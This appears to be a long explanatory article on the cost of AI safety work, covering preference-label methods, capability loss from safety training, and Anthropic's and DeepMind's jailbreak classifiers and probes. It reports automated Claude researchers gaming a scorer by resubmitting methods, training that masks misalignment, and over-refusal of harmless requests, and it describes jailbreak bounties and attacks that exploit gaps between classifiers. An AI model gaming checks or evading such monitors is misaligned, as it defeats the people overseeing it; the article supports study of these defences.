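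GRPO requires the language model to write more answers per prompt, so it saves memory more reliably than it saves computation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some researchers leave that step out, but the model then learns less from very hard prompts where only one answer succeeds.

### What developers use in 2026

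Published recipes mix these methods. According to Lambert, the open models Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 use DPO, while NVIDIA's Nemotron models use reinforcement learning with both human and AI feedback. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 build preference pairs by treating a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. These labels cost almost nothing, but they reflect harm only to the extent that the two models' answers differ in it.

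On-policy distillation has also become popular, and Lambert lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained this way. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then favours the tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one score per answer, but someone must first train a good teacher, and the two models normally have to divide text into the same tokens.

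Developers still use written principles to train models for safety. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, and OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer to its written safety policies. Neither method has eliminated the need for people. Leading companies do not disclose what share of their preference labels comes from people, but Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage.

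| Year | Change | What it removed | What it saved | What developers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reward model | Human rating of all behaviour | 5,500 comparisons replaced about 930 hours of viewing per Atari agent | Direct human judgement of most behaviour |
| 2022 | Constitutional AI | Human labels for harm | 182,831 human labels, and relabelling when the principles change | Human review of individual harm judgements |
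| 2023 | AI labels for whole tasks | Human labels for helpfulness as well as harm | About $0.61 of $0.67 per label, as Lee and colleagues estimated | Some agreement with human preferences |
| 2023 | DPO | Reward model, value model and new answers during training | Two of PPO's four models; related methods used about 9 percent of PPO's computing | A little quality, and feedback on the model's latest answers |
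| 2024 | GRPO | Value model | Memory for one large model | Extra computing to write several answers per prompt |
| 2025 | Sending hard cases to people | Human labels for easy comparisons | 89 percent if people label a tenth of cases at $1 each | Human review of cases that only look easy |
| 2025–26 | On-policy distillation | Separate scoring of each whole answer | Preference labels for the student, if the teacher already has the desired behaviour | Independence from the teacher's mistakes |

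## Does safety training make models less capable?

Cheaper labels and simpler algorithms save developers money, but they don't help customers if safety training makes the model worse at its job. This loss of capability was large in the first experiments on InstructGPT. It seemed to disappear in bigger models, then came back once developers began training models to reason.

### What InstructGPT lost

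Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on public benchmarks before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the 175-billion-parameter model was worse at answering questions about a passage (SQuADv2 and DROP), translating French into English, and picking a sensible ending for a short description (HellaSwag). It improved on a few tests, such as judging whether a conclusion follows from a text.

The researchers recovered most of the loss by continuing to train on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. They called this PPO-ptx. The model maximises

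average of [*r* − β log(*p*/*q*)] + γ × average of log *P*(*x*)

The first average is the usual RLHF objective over customers' prompts. In the second, *P*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a passage *x* of pretraining text, and γ, set to 27.8, controls how much the second average counts. An update that raises the reward model's score but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text now improves the objective less.

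| Benchmark (175B model) | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

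When the prompt included worked examples, the mixture restored all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. Without examples, it restored only 15 percent of the performance lost on DROP.

That last figure probably overstates how much ability the model lost. A version of GPT-3 that had only imitated the contractors' answers scored 15.8 on DROP without examples and 35.9 with them, slightly above the original GPT-3, so it could still do the task when examples showed the expected kind of answer. DROP expects a few words, such as "25 to 44", and marks answers by their overlap with the expected words, so a full sentence loses points even when it is right. But reinforcement learning also lowered the score with examples, and answer style is less likely to explain that drop.

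A simpler remedy would be to raise β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but even 100 times the default value did not restore the scores, and the model earned much less reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts rarely require.

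PPO-ptx doubled the time reinforcement learning took, though fine-tuning still took little compute compared with pretraining. It also lost a little of RLHF's gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25 percent of the time, the RLHF model 75 percent and the PPO-ptx model 69 percent. Labelers liked the RLHF and PPO-ptx models about equally.

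### Larger models gained

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported a more favorable result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes on two sets of human comparisons, one about helpfulness and one from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. Small models performed much worse after this training, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on benchmarks when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming. The researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities was "an almost-categorical no" for large models. Askell and colleagues had found the year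 before that modest interventions did not reduce large models' performance.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and still scored lower on some tests after safety training. The choice of tests also matters. Anthropic averaged seven benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and left out DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, the three on which InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3. But the trend with size within Anthropic's experiments is clear, and it fits earlier evidence that bigger models forget less when they learn something new. Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that researchers who study only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones, yet most later research on capability loss uses small models.

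### The tax on reasoning

Training a model to reason at length tends to weaken its earlier safety training, so developers add more safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the added training affects the model's reasoning in *Safety Tax*.

Their main subject was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary chat model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all of its parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses from each of two datasets, training separately on each set for five passes. Answers in their own dataset, DirectRefusal, have a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning before the response. They then tested the model's mathematics on AIME 2024 and MATH500 and its graduate-level science on GPQA. They also asked it 1,000 harmful questions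 and had another model judge its answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

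DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left the model giving harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model. The AIME figures are rough because the exam has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40 to 13 percent is a difference of eight questions. The drop on MATH500 is much harder to attribute to chance.

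Two other reasoning models built from the same chat model also lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, one of them, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, while the other, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, lost only 1 point. SafeChain's text came from a relative of the distilled model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text resembling a model's own does less damage. SafeChain also improved the distilled model's safety less, cutting harmful answers only from 51 to 42 percent.

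This safety training took very little compute. DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight GPUs, and SafeChain took fifteen. A regulator who looked only at the compute bill would have concluded that the method was cheap enough to require.

But the experiment was harsher than what developers do. The model was trained only on harmful questions, without the mathematics or ordinary requests that could have helped preserve its other skills. PPO-ptx had shown the value of mixing in other data, and DeepSeek describes a final stage of R1's training that works on helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues showed that careless safety training can severely damage the capabilities of a 32-billion-parameter model, well above the size at which Anthropic's models had started to gain. They thought the loss seemed unavoidable, but their experiment doesn't establish that.

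### Changing fewer directions

By February 2026, researchers had tried enough ways to fix this that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) could sort them into those that improve the datasets and those that change the algorithms. The algorithms are easier to compare because researchers can test them on the same data.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed only how the model learns from it. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a matrix *W* independently. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which other researchers had invented to save memory, freezes *W* and learns a restricted correction:

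*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If *W* is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 10,000 when *r* = 1. A correction with *r* = 1 can respond to only one pattern in the layer's input and add only one pattern to its output.

Teaching a model to refuse may require only a small change, since earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can largely control whether it refuses. By contrast, full fine-tuning on refusal data changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that the unnecessary changes damaged the model's reasoning.

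The tests covered models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. With *r* = 1, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original. The 14-billion model scored slightly lower on programming and the 8-billion model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7-billion model improved. In the 14-billion model, correcting only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as correcting them all.

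The researchers also proved a result about a simplified linear model in which the old and new tasks use separate directions in the input. If *r* exceeds what the new task needs, the harm to the old task is at most about

*C* × (excess rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old task)

where *C* is the error of a model that has learned nothing about the old task, and the intrinsic dimension is roughly how many directions that task depends on. One unit of excess can cost up to 83 percent of *C* when the dimension is 1.2, but less than 1 percent when it is 118.5. On this account, LoRA spares reasoning because reasoning draws on many directions and refusal on few. The theory predicts that LoRA should do worse at protecting simpler skills, and it did fail on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model tested on instruction-following. That model was also much smaller than the others, however, so the failure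 could have another cause.

### Steering around general skills

LoRA limits the size of the correction but doesn't control what it disturbs. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method that finds directions general tasks barely use and lets safety training change the model only along those.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and computes its one output by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. On mathematics, programming and everyday questions, the second input is always zero. Safety training would add 3 to the first weight and 4 to the second, but NSPO keeps only the change to the second weight. A mathematics question with inputs (2, 0) then produces the same output as before, while a harmful request with inputs (1, 1) produces an output 4 higher.

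Real layers have thousands of inputs, and the unused directions are usually combinations of inputs rather than single ones. The researchers ran 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematical and programming text through the model and recorded each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix *K*. A change Δ to the weights *W* keeps the layer's outputs for these inputs the same if Δ*K* = 0, since then (*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*. NSPO uses standard linear algebra to find the directions that satisfy this condition, then projects every safety update onto them. Few directions are completely unused in practice, so NSPO also accepts those whose use falls below a small threshold.

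On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, NSPO cut harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 13.8 to 0.5 percent. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark went from 74.8 to 75.1 percent, and its programming score barely changed. An earlier method, W-DOOR, made the model equally safe on HarmBench but halved its MATH score to 37.2 percent. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, NSPO cut harmful answers from 7.5 to 0.2 percent, but a measure of instruction-following fell from 96.2 to 93.2. NSPO's projection made each training step 5 to 8 percent slower.

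Some trade-off remained. When Niu and colleagues increased the general text they recorded from 500 samples to 2,000, the model kept more of its abilities but became less safe, because fewer unused directions remained. The method also doesn't guarantee the preservation of skills that use directions missing from the recorded text. Niu and colleagues also found, as Ouyang and colleagues had, that the ordinary penalty on drift is a poor substitute, because it protected general skills mainly by weakening the safety training.

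### Smaller steps

Proximal supervised fine-tuning (PSFT) borrows PPO's limit on each update. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, which often require the largest changes to its existing behavior. The method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) stops training on a token once its probability has risen by 28 percent since the last reference copy of the model. A token that started at 10 percent can reach 12.8 percent before training on it pauses until the software updates the copy.

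The paper's most detailed figures come from teaching models mathematics, so they tell us more about forgetting in general than about safety. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on mathematics benchmarks from 38.0 to 48.0, but its instruction-following score fell from 73.9 to 54.4. With PSFT, the mathematics average rose to 47.0 and the instruction-following score fell only to 73.0. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's instruction-following score fell from 78.1 to 33.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.8 with PSFT. However, when a short period of ordinary fine-tuning preceded PSFT, mathematics scores improved slightly but instruction-following collapsed again.

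*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight loss of capability. NSPO's results on Qwen are better. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) trains reasoning models for safety on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that software can check.

### Automating the search for fixes

Human researchers devised each of these methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 devise methods instead. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks and invasion of privacy. For each one, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. A copy would read the literature and the other copies' results, propose a training method,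 and use it to train a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. Claude could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and a monitor read the code to enforce this.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy, 67 percent for jailbreaks, 82 percent for deception and 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

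All of these methods passed a capability check, but the check was lenient. A method failed only if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. If a benchmark has 500 questions and the original model gets 70 percent right, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so a method could lower the score by 8 points and still pass. The check also covered only general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure, and that they did not test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

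The search was inexpensive, at about $4 per hour for each copy of Claude. The team of five copies overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, which cost about $128 excluding GPUs. The 28 human researchers earned $150 an hour for up to eight hours each. The comparison favors Claude, however, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. The monitors also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

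In one experiment on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, its best dataset, about 2,400 examples, had closed 65 percent of the gap on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. In this experiment, the researchers also rejected datasets that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Anthropic calls the dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to address many problems besides these ten.

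### What refusal scores miss

Apart from that experiment, researchers tested LoRA, NSPO, PSFT and Claude's fixes on open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and mostly 14 billion or fewer. If Anthropic's 2022 trend still holds, larger models should lose less capability. But today's leading models also do work that these benchmarks don't test, such as long programming projects, and a small loss of accuracy at each step could add up over hundreds of steps.

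The safety side of the comparison is weaker still. Huang and colleagues, like Xue and Mirzasoleiman, count an answer as safe if another model judges it harmless, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Neither paper measured how often the trained models refused harmless requests. A model can also seem safer on such a test because it has become less competent. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks what "the f word" is in Spanish. The original reasoning model worked out the answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong, which they suggest may be a result of its weaker reasoning.

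Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks because, they said, jailbreaks call for other defences, such as classifiers. Niu and colleagues included prompts written to get around refusals, but these came from fixed, published collections, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the model.

Safety training can also fit an evaluation too closely. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations reduced the misbehaviour that evaluation measured, but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Anthropic considered such training risky because it hides the problem without fixing it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved the model's behaviour more broadly, even though this material looked nothing like the evaluation.

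## How did jailbreak classifiers fall from a quarter of a model's compute to about one percent?

Safety training does little to stop prepared jailbreaks. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training blocked only 14 percent of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. A safety classifier can catch many of the others. Because it is a separate model, it can't make the main model worse at mathematics or programming, but it adds computation to every exchange.

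Anthropic has published how much compute its classifiers used at most stages of their development, which makes them the best-documented case of an expensive safety method becoming cheap. Their compute use fell overall, but one of the changes raised it by half.

### A prototype too costly to deploy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, adapted the idea behind Constitutional AI. They wrote a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without harmlessness training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds, and software translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied them. The researchers fine-tuned language models to tell the two kinds apart. As with Constitutional AI, they can change the list without paying for new human labels.

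The system used an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which read the answer as the main model wrote it. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate crossed a threshold. Checking every token let users see the text as the model produced it, although waiting for the whole answer would have been simpler.

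In the prototype, both classifiers were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

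This system could not have been sold commercially, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking everything with a comparably capable model can double the cost of a service. Anthropic acknowledged that such a system "might not be practical to deploy".

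### The first deployable version

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They had found that smaller classifiers were less robust when trained on the same data, but that more training data and more kinds of variation improved robustness, so they increased both. They also lengthened the list of harmless subjects and adjusted the thresholds.

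The new classifiers cut the success rate of the synthetic jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier, without fine-tuning. All three prompted versions used more compute than the fine-tuned classifiers and stopped fewer attacks.

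Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7 percent by applying approximate costs per input and output token to a random sample of Claude.ai queries. They assumed an efficient implementation, in which the software stores calculations on repeated text instead of repeating them.

The human attackers had tested only the prototype, so in February 2025 Anthropic opened the cheaper system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The cheaper system was not necessarily weaker than the prototype, because these participants got immediate feedback from an automatic grader, while most of the earlier attackers could retry a submitted jailbreak only once.

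An overhead of 23.7 percent is still more than twice the 10 percent that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

### Reusing the main model's work

A separate classifier has to interpret a text before it can judge whether the text is harmful, and the main model has already done most of that interpretation. For each token, every layer of the main model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The computer normally discards them afterward.

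*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to use these numbers. The one that needs less computing is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score for how harmful the text seems. The other retrains a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the original layers below, so it adds only one layer of computing.

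A probe scores every token, and the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. Averaging them works badly on long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is about 0.06, which looks harmless. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by keeping a running average, in which each new token's score counts for half and the previous average for the other half, and taking its highest value. Here the running average reaches about 0.9 by the end of the harmful passage, however long the rest of the prompt is.

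The researchers trained all their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested them on a range of harmless prompts and roughly 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 from people who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The retrained layer, whose overhead the researchers estimated at about 4 percent, did slightly better than a separate classifier with an overhead of 25 percent. The probe with the running average had an overhead of about 0.1 percent, and its performance fell between that of separate classifiers with overheads of 2 and 9 percent. Retraining more than one layer did not clearly improve performance.

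Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, so the overheads of 4 and 0.1 percent are illustrative. The study also looked only at prompts, not answers, although prompts account for most of the tokens a service processes. More seriously, the attackers had aimed their prompts at other classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues warned that the probes might do worse against people attacking them directly.

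### The arithmetic of a cascade

The same study combined cheap and expensive classifiers in a cascade. The cheap classifier reads everything, and the expensive one reads only what the cheap one passes on. The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, *C*₂ is the cost of the expensive one and *f* is the fraction of exchanges that reach it. Harmful requests are so rare that *f* depends almost entirely on how often the cheap classifier passes on harmless ones.

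Suppose the second-stage classifier is as large as the main model, so running it on all traffic would add 100 percent to the compute. If a probe that adds 0.1 percent screens everything and sends 5 percent of the traffic to that classifier, the overhead is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.1 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, cascades starting with a probe or a retrained layer cut the compute used for classification more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

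The first classifier in a cascade can be mediocre because the exchanges it flags go to a larger classifier instead of being refused. A student whose chemistry question trips the probe will still get an answer if the larger classifier finds nothing wrong. The developer can therefore set the probe's threshold low. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the larger classifier alone, because the two classifiers made different mistakes and the first cleared some harmless prompts that the larger one would have blocked.

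The drawback is that an attacker may need to beat only the smaller, weaker classifier, because the larger one never checks what the smaller one lets through.

### A step that raised the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by attacking the earlier design again. They found jailbreaks that succeeded because the input classifier never read the answer and the output classifier never read the prompt, which would have shown what the answer was about. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another. The researchers worried that attackers would find others that reduced the model's capability less.

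A single exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It first checks the prompt, then reads the answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

The researchers compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got past the safeguards on more than five of eight forbidden questions and drew out at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the old pair worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

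The new exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the pair, because it read the answers with a model the size of Haiku, while the researchers' version of the pair had used a smaller one. If the pair's overhead was 23.7 percent, the exchange classifier's was about 36 percent. A company that stopped here would have had better protection, but even fewer of its competitors would have matched that overhead.

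### Two classifiers for less than the price of one

The researchers then placed a smaller exchange classifier, which used about a third as much compute, in front of a full-sized one. The small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10 percent to the larger one.

Suppose one check by the large classifier uses one unit of compute. For 1,000 exchanges, the small classifier uses 1,000 × ⅓, or 333 units, and the large one uses 100. The total is 433 units, compared with 1,000 if the large classifier read everything. The small classifier, which reads every exchange, accounts for 77 percent of the total, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute it uses per exchange.

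This calculation gives a 2.3-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues also moved to a newer version of Haiku and made the software more efficient, which brought the reported reduction to 5.4-fold compared with the original exchange classifier. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as before. None of these attacks got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

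### What a probe costs

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. For every activation, a probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues work through an example based on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. For a small classifier with 4 billion parameters, that comes to

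2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations per token

The probe needs about 21,000 times less calculation than the small classifier. The main model in this example has 27 billion parameters and, at two operations per parameter, uses 54 billion operations per token. The small classifier would add 15 percent to that, and the probe would add 0.0007 percent.

Probes also save time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds to check a prompt on a consumer graphics card. A probe that reused the main model's calculations added about 4 milliseconds.

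### Training a probe to watch an answer unfold

A probe that uses little compute doesn't help much if it constantly raises false alarms, since every alarm sends an exchange to the classifier that uses far more. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the probe's training, which they call smoothing and a weighted loss.

Smoothing averages the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, where a positive score indicates harm. Suppose a history essay mentions a nerve agent once, and that word scores 8 while the 15 tokens around it score −2. The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, so the probe doesn't flag the essay. A passage of real instructions would score high on token after token, so its average would be high too. In use, the software keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number.

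The weighted loss deals with a problem in the training data, whose labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations might open with the same innocent discussion of household chemicals, but one stays innocent and the other ends with instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmless in the first and harmful in the second, so the probe learns to score it at 50 percent. That score is too high in both cases, because nothing harmful has happened yet.

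Cunningham and colleagues weight each token by the exponential of its score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can now give the opening a low score in both conversations with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score where the harm appears. In an innocent conversation, a single confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so the penalty is large. This weighting suits the system because one alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

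Probes with both changes let through the fewest attacks, and those with neither let through the most. Using activations from every layer instead of a few also helped. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks, fewer than the cascade's small classifier and nearly as few as the large one.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two language models, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score after passing an exchange to the large classifier, and bases its verdict on a weighted average of 55 percent probe and 45 percent classifier.

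### From 23.7 percent to about 1 percent

Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges. Treating the probe as free, the cascade formula gives

cost = 0 + 0.055 × *C*₂

so 1,000 exchanges cost 55 units, compared with 433 for the previous cascade. That is a saving of 7.9 times, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with the original exchange classifier, the new system is about 40 times cheaper.

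The table gives their comparison of the four systems. The third column is a conversion that assumes the older pair of classifiers had the 23.7 percent overhead from 2025.

| System | Compute, with the older pair as 100 | Approximate overhead | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
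| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The last overhead is 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent, or 0.83 percent. This conversion is rough because the pair in the 2026 comparison had a smaller output classifier than the 2025 pair and guarded a different model.

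Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, an overhead of roughly 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The percentage depends on the cost of running the main model as well as the classifier. A classifier that adds 1 percent to the cost of one model adds 2 percent to that of a model that costs half as much to run. Anthropic's Sonnet models are smaller than its Opus models, so the overhead during the December trial was probably above 1 percent.

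The table also suggests that the system that used the least compute was the most robust, but the evidence for that is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would have turned up one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The differences between the last three systems are based on even smaller numbers. On the other hand, Anthropic gave the people who attacked the two cascades more help than earlier attackers had, including sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000.

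### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, like Anthropic, found that probes could do most of the classification. They built probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to test its defences, and both look like ordinary programming.

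The researchers compared their probes with language models instructed to classify each prompt. To rank the classifiers, they combined false alarms and missed attacks into a single error rate, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 2.04 percent. The probe the researchers selected had a rate of 2.64 percent at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the simplest linear probe had a rate of 6.18 percent.

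Much of that improvement came from better ways of combining scores across long prompts, some about a million tokens long. The researchers also trained an older probe design directly on long prompts. Its error was slightly lower, at 2.38 percent, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The new designs came close to that accuracy after training only on short prompts, though other differences between training and use remained a problem. The researchers automated part of the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between the starting probe and the best achievable result.

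DeepMind's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. It relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to the language model only when the score falls in between. When it sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. DeepMind also found that a cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. By the cascade formula, sending Flash 8 percent of prompts of average length should cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a setting that uses Flash less often, or from prompts that were shorter than average.

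That fraction compares the cascade's cost with the cost of using Flash as the classifier. Flash is also the model being protected, so checking every prompt with it would at most roughly double the cost of the service. The cascade would add a fiftieth of that increase, an overhead of at most about 2 percent, which is in the same range as Anthropic's.

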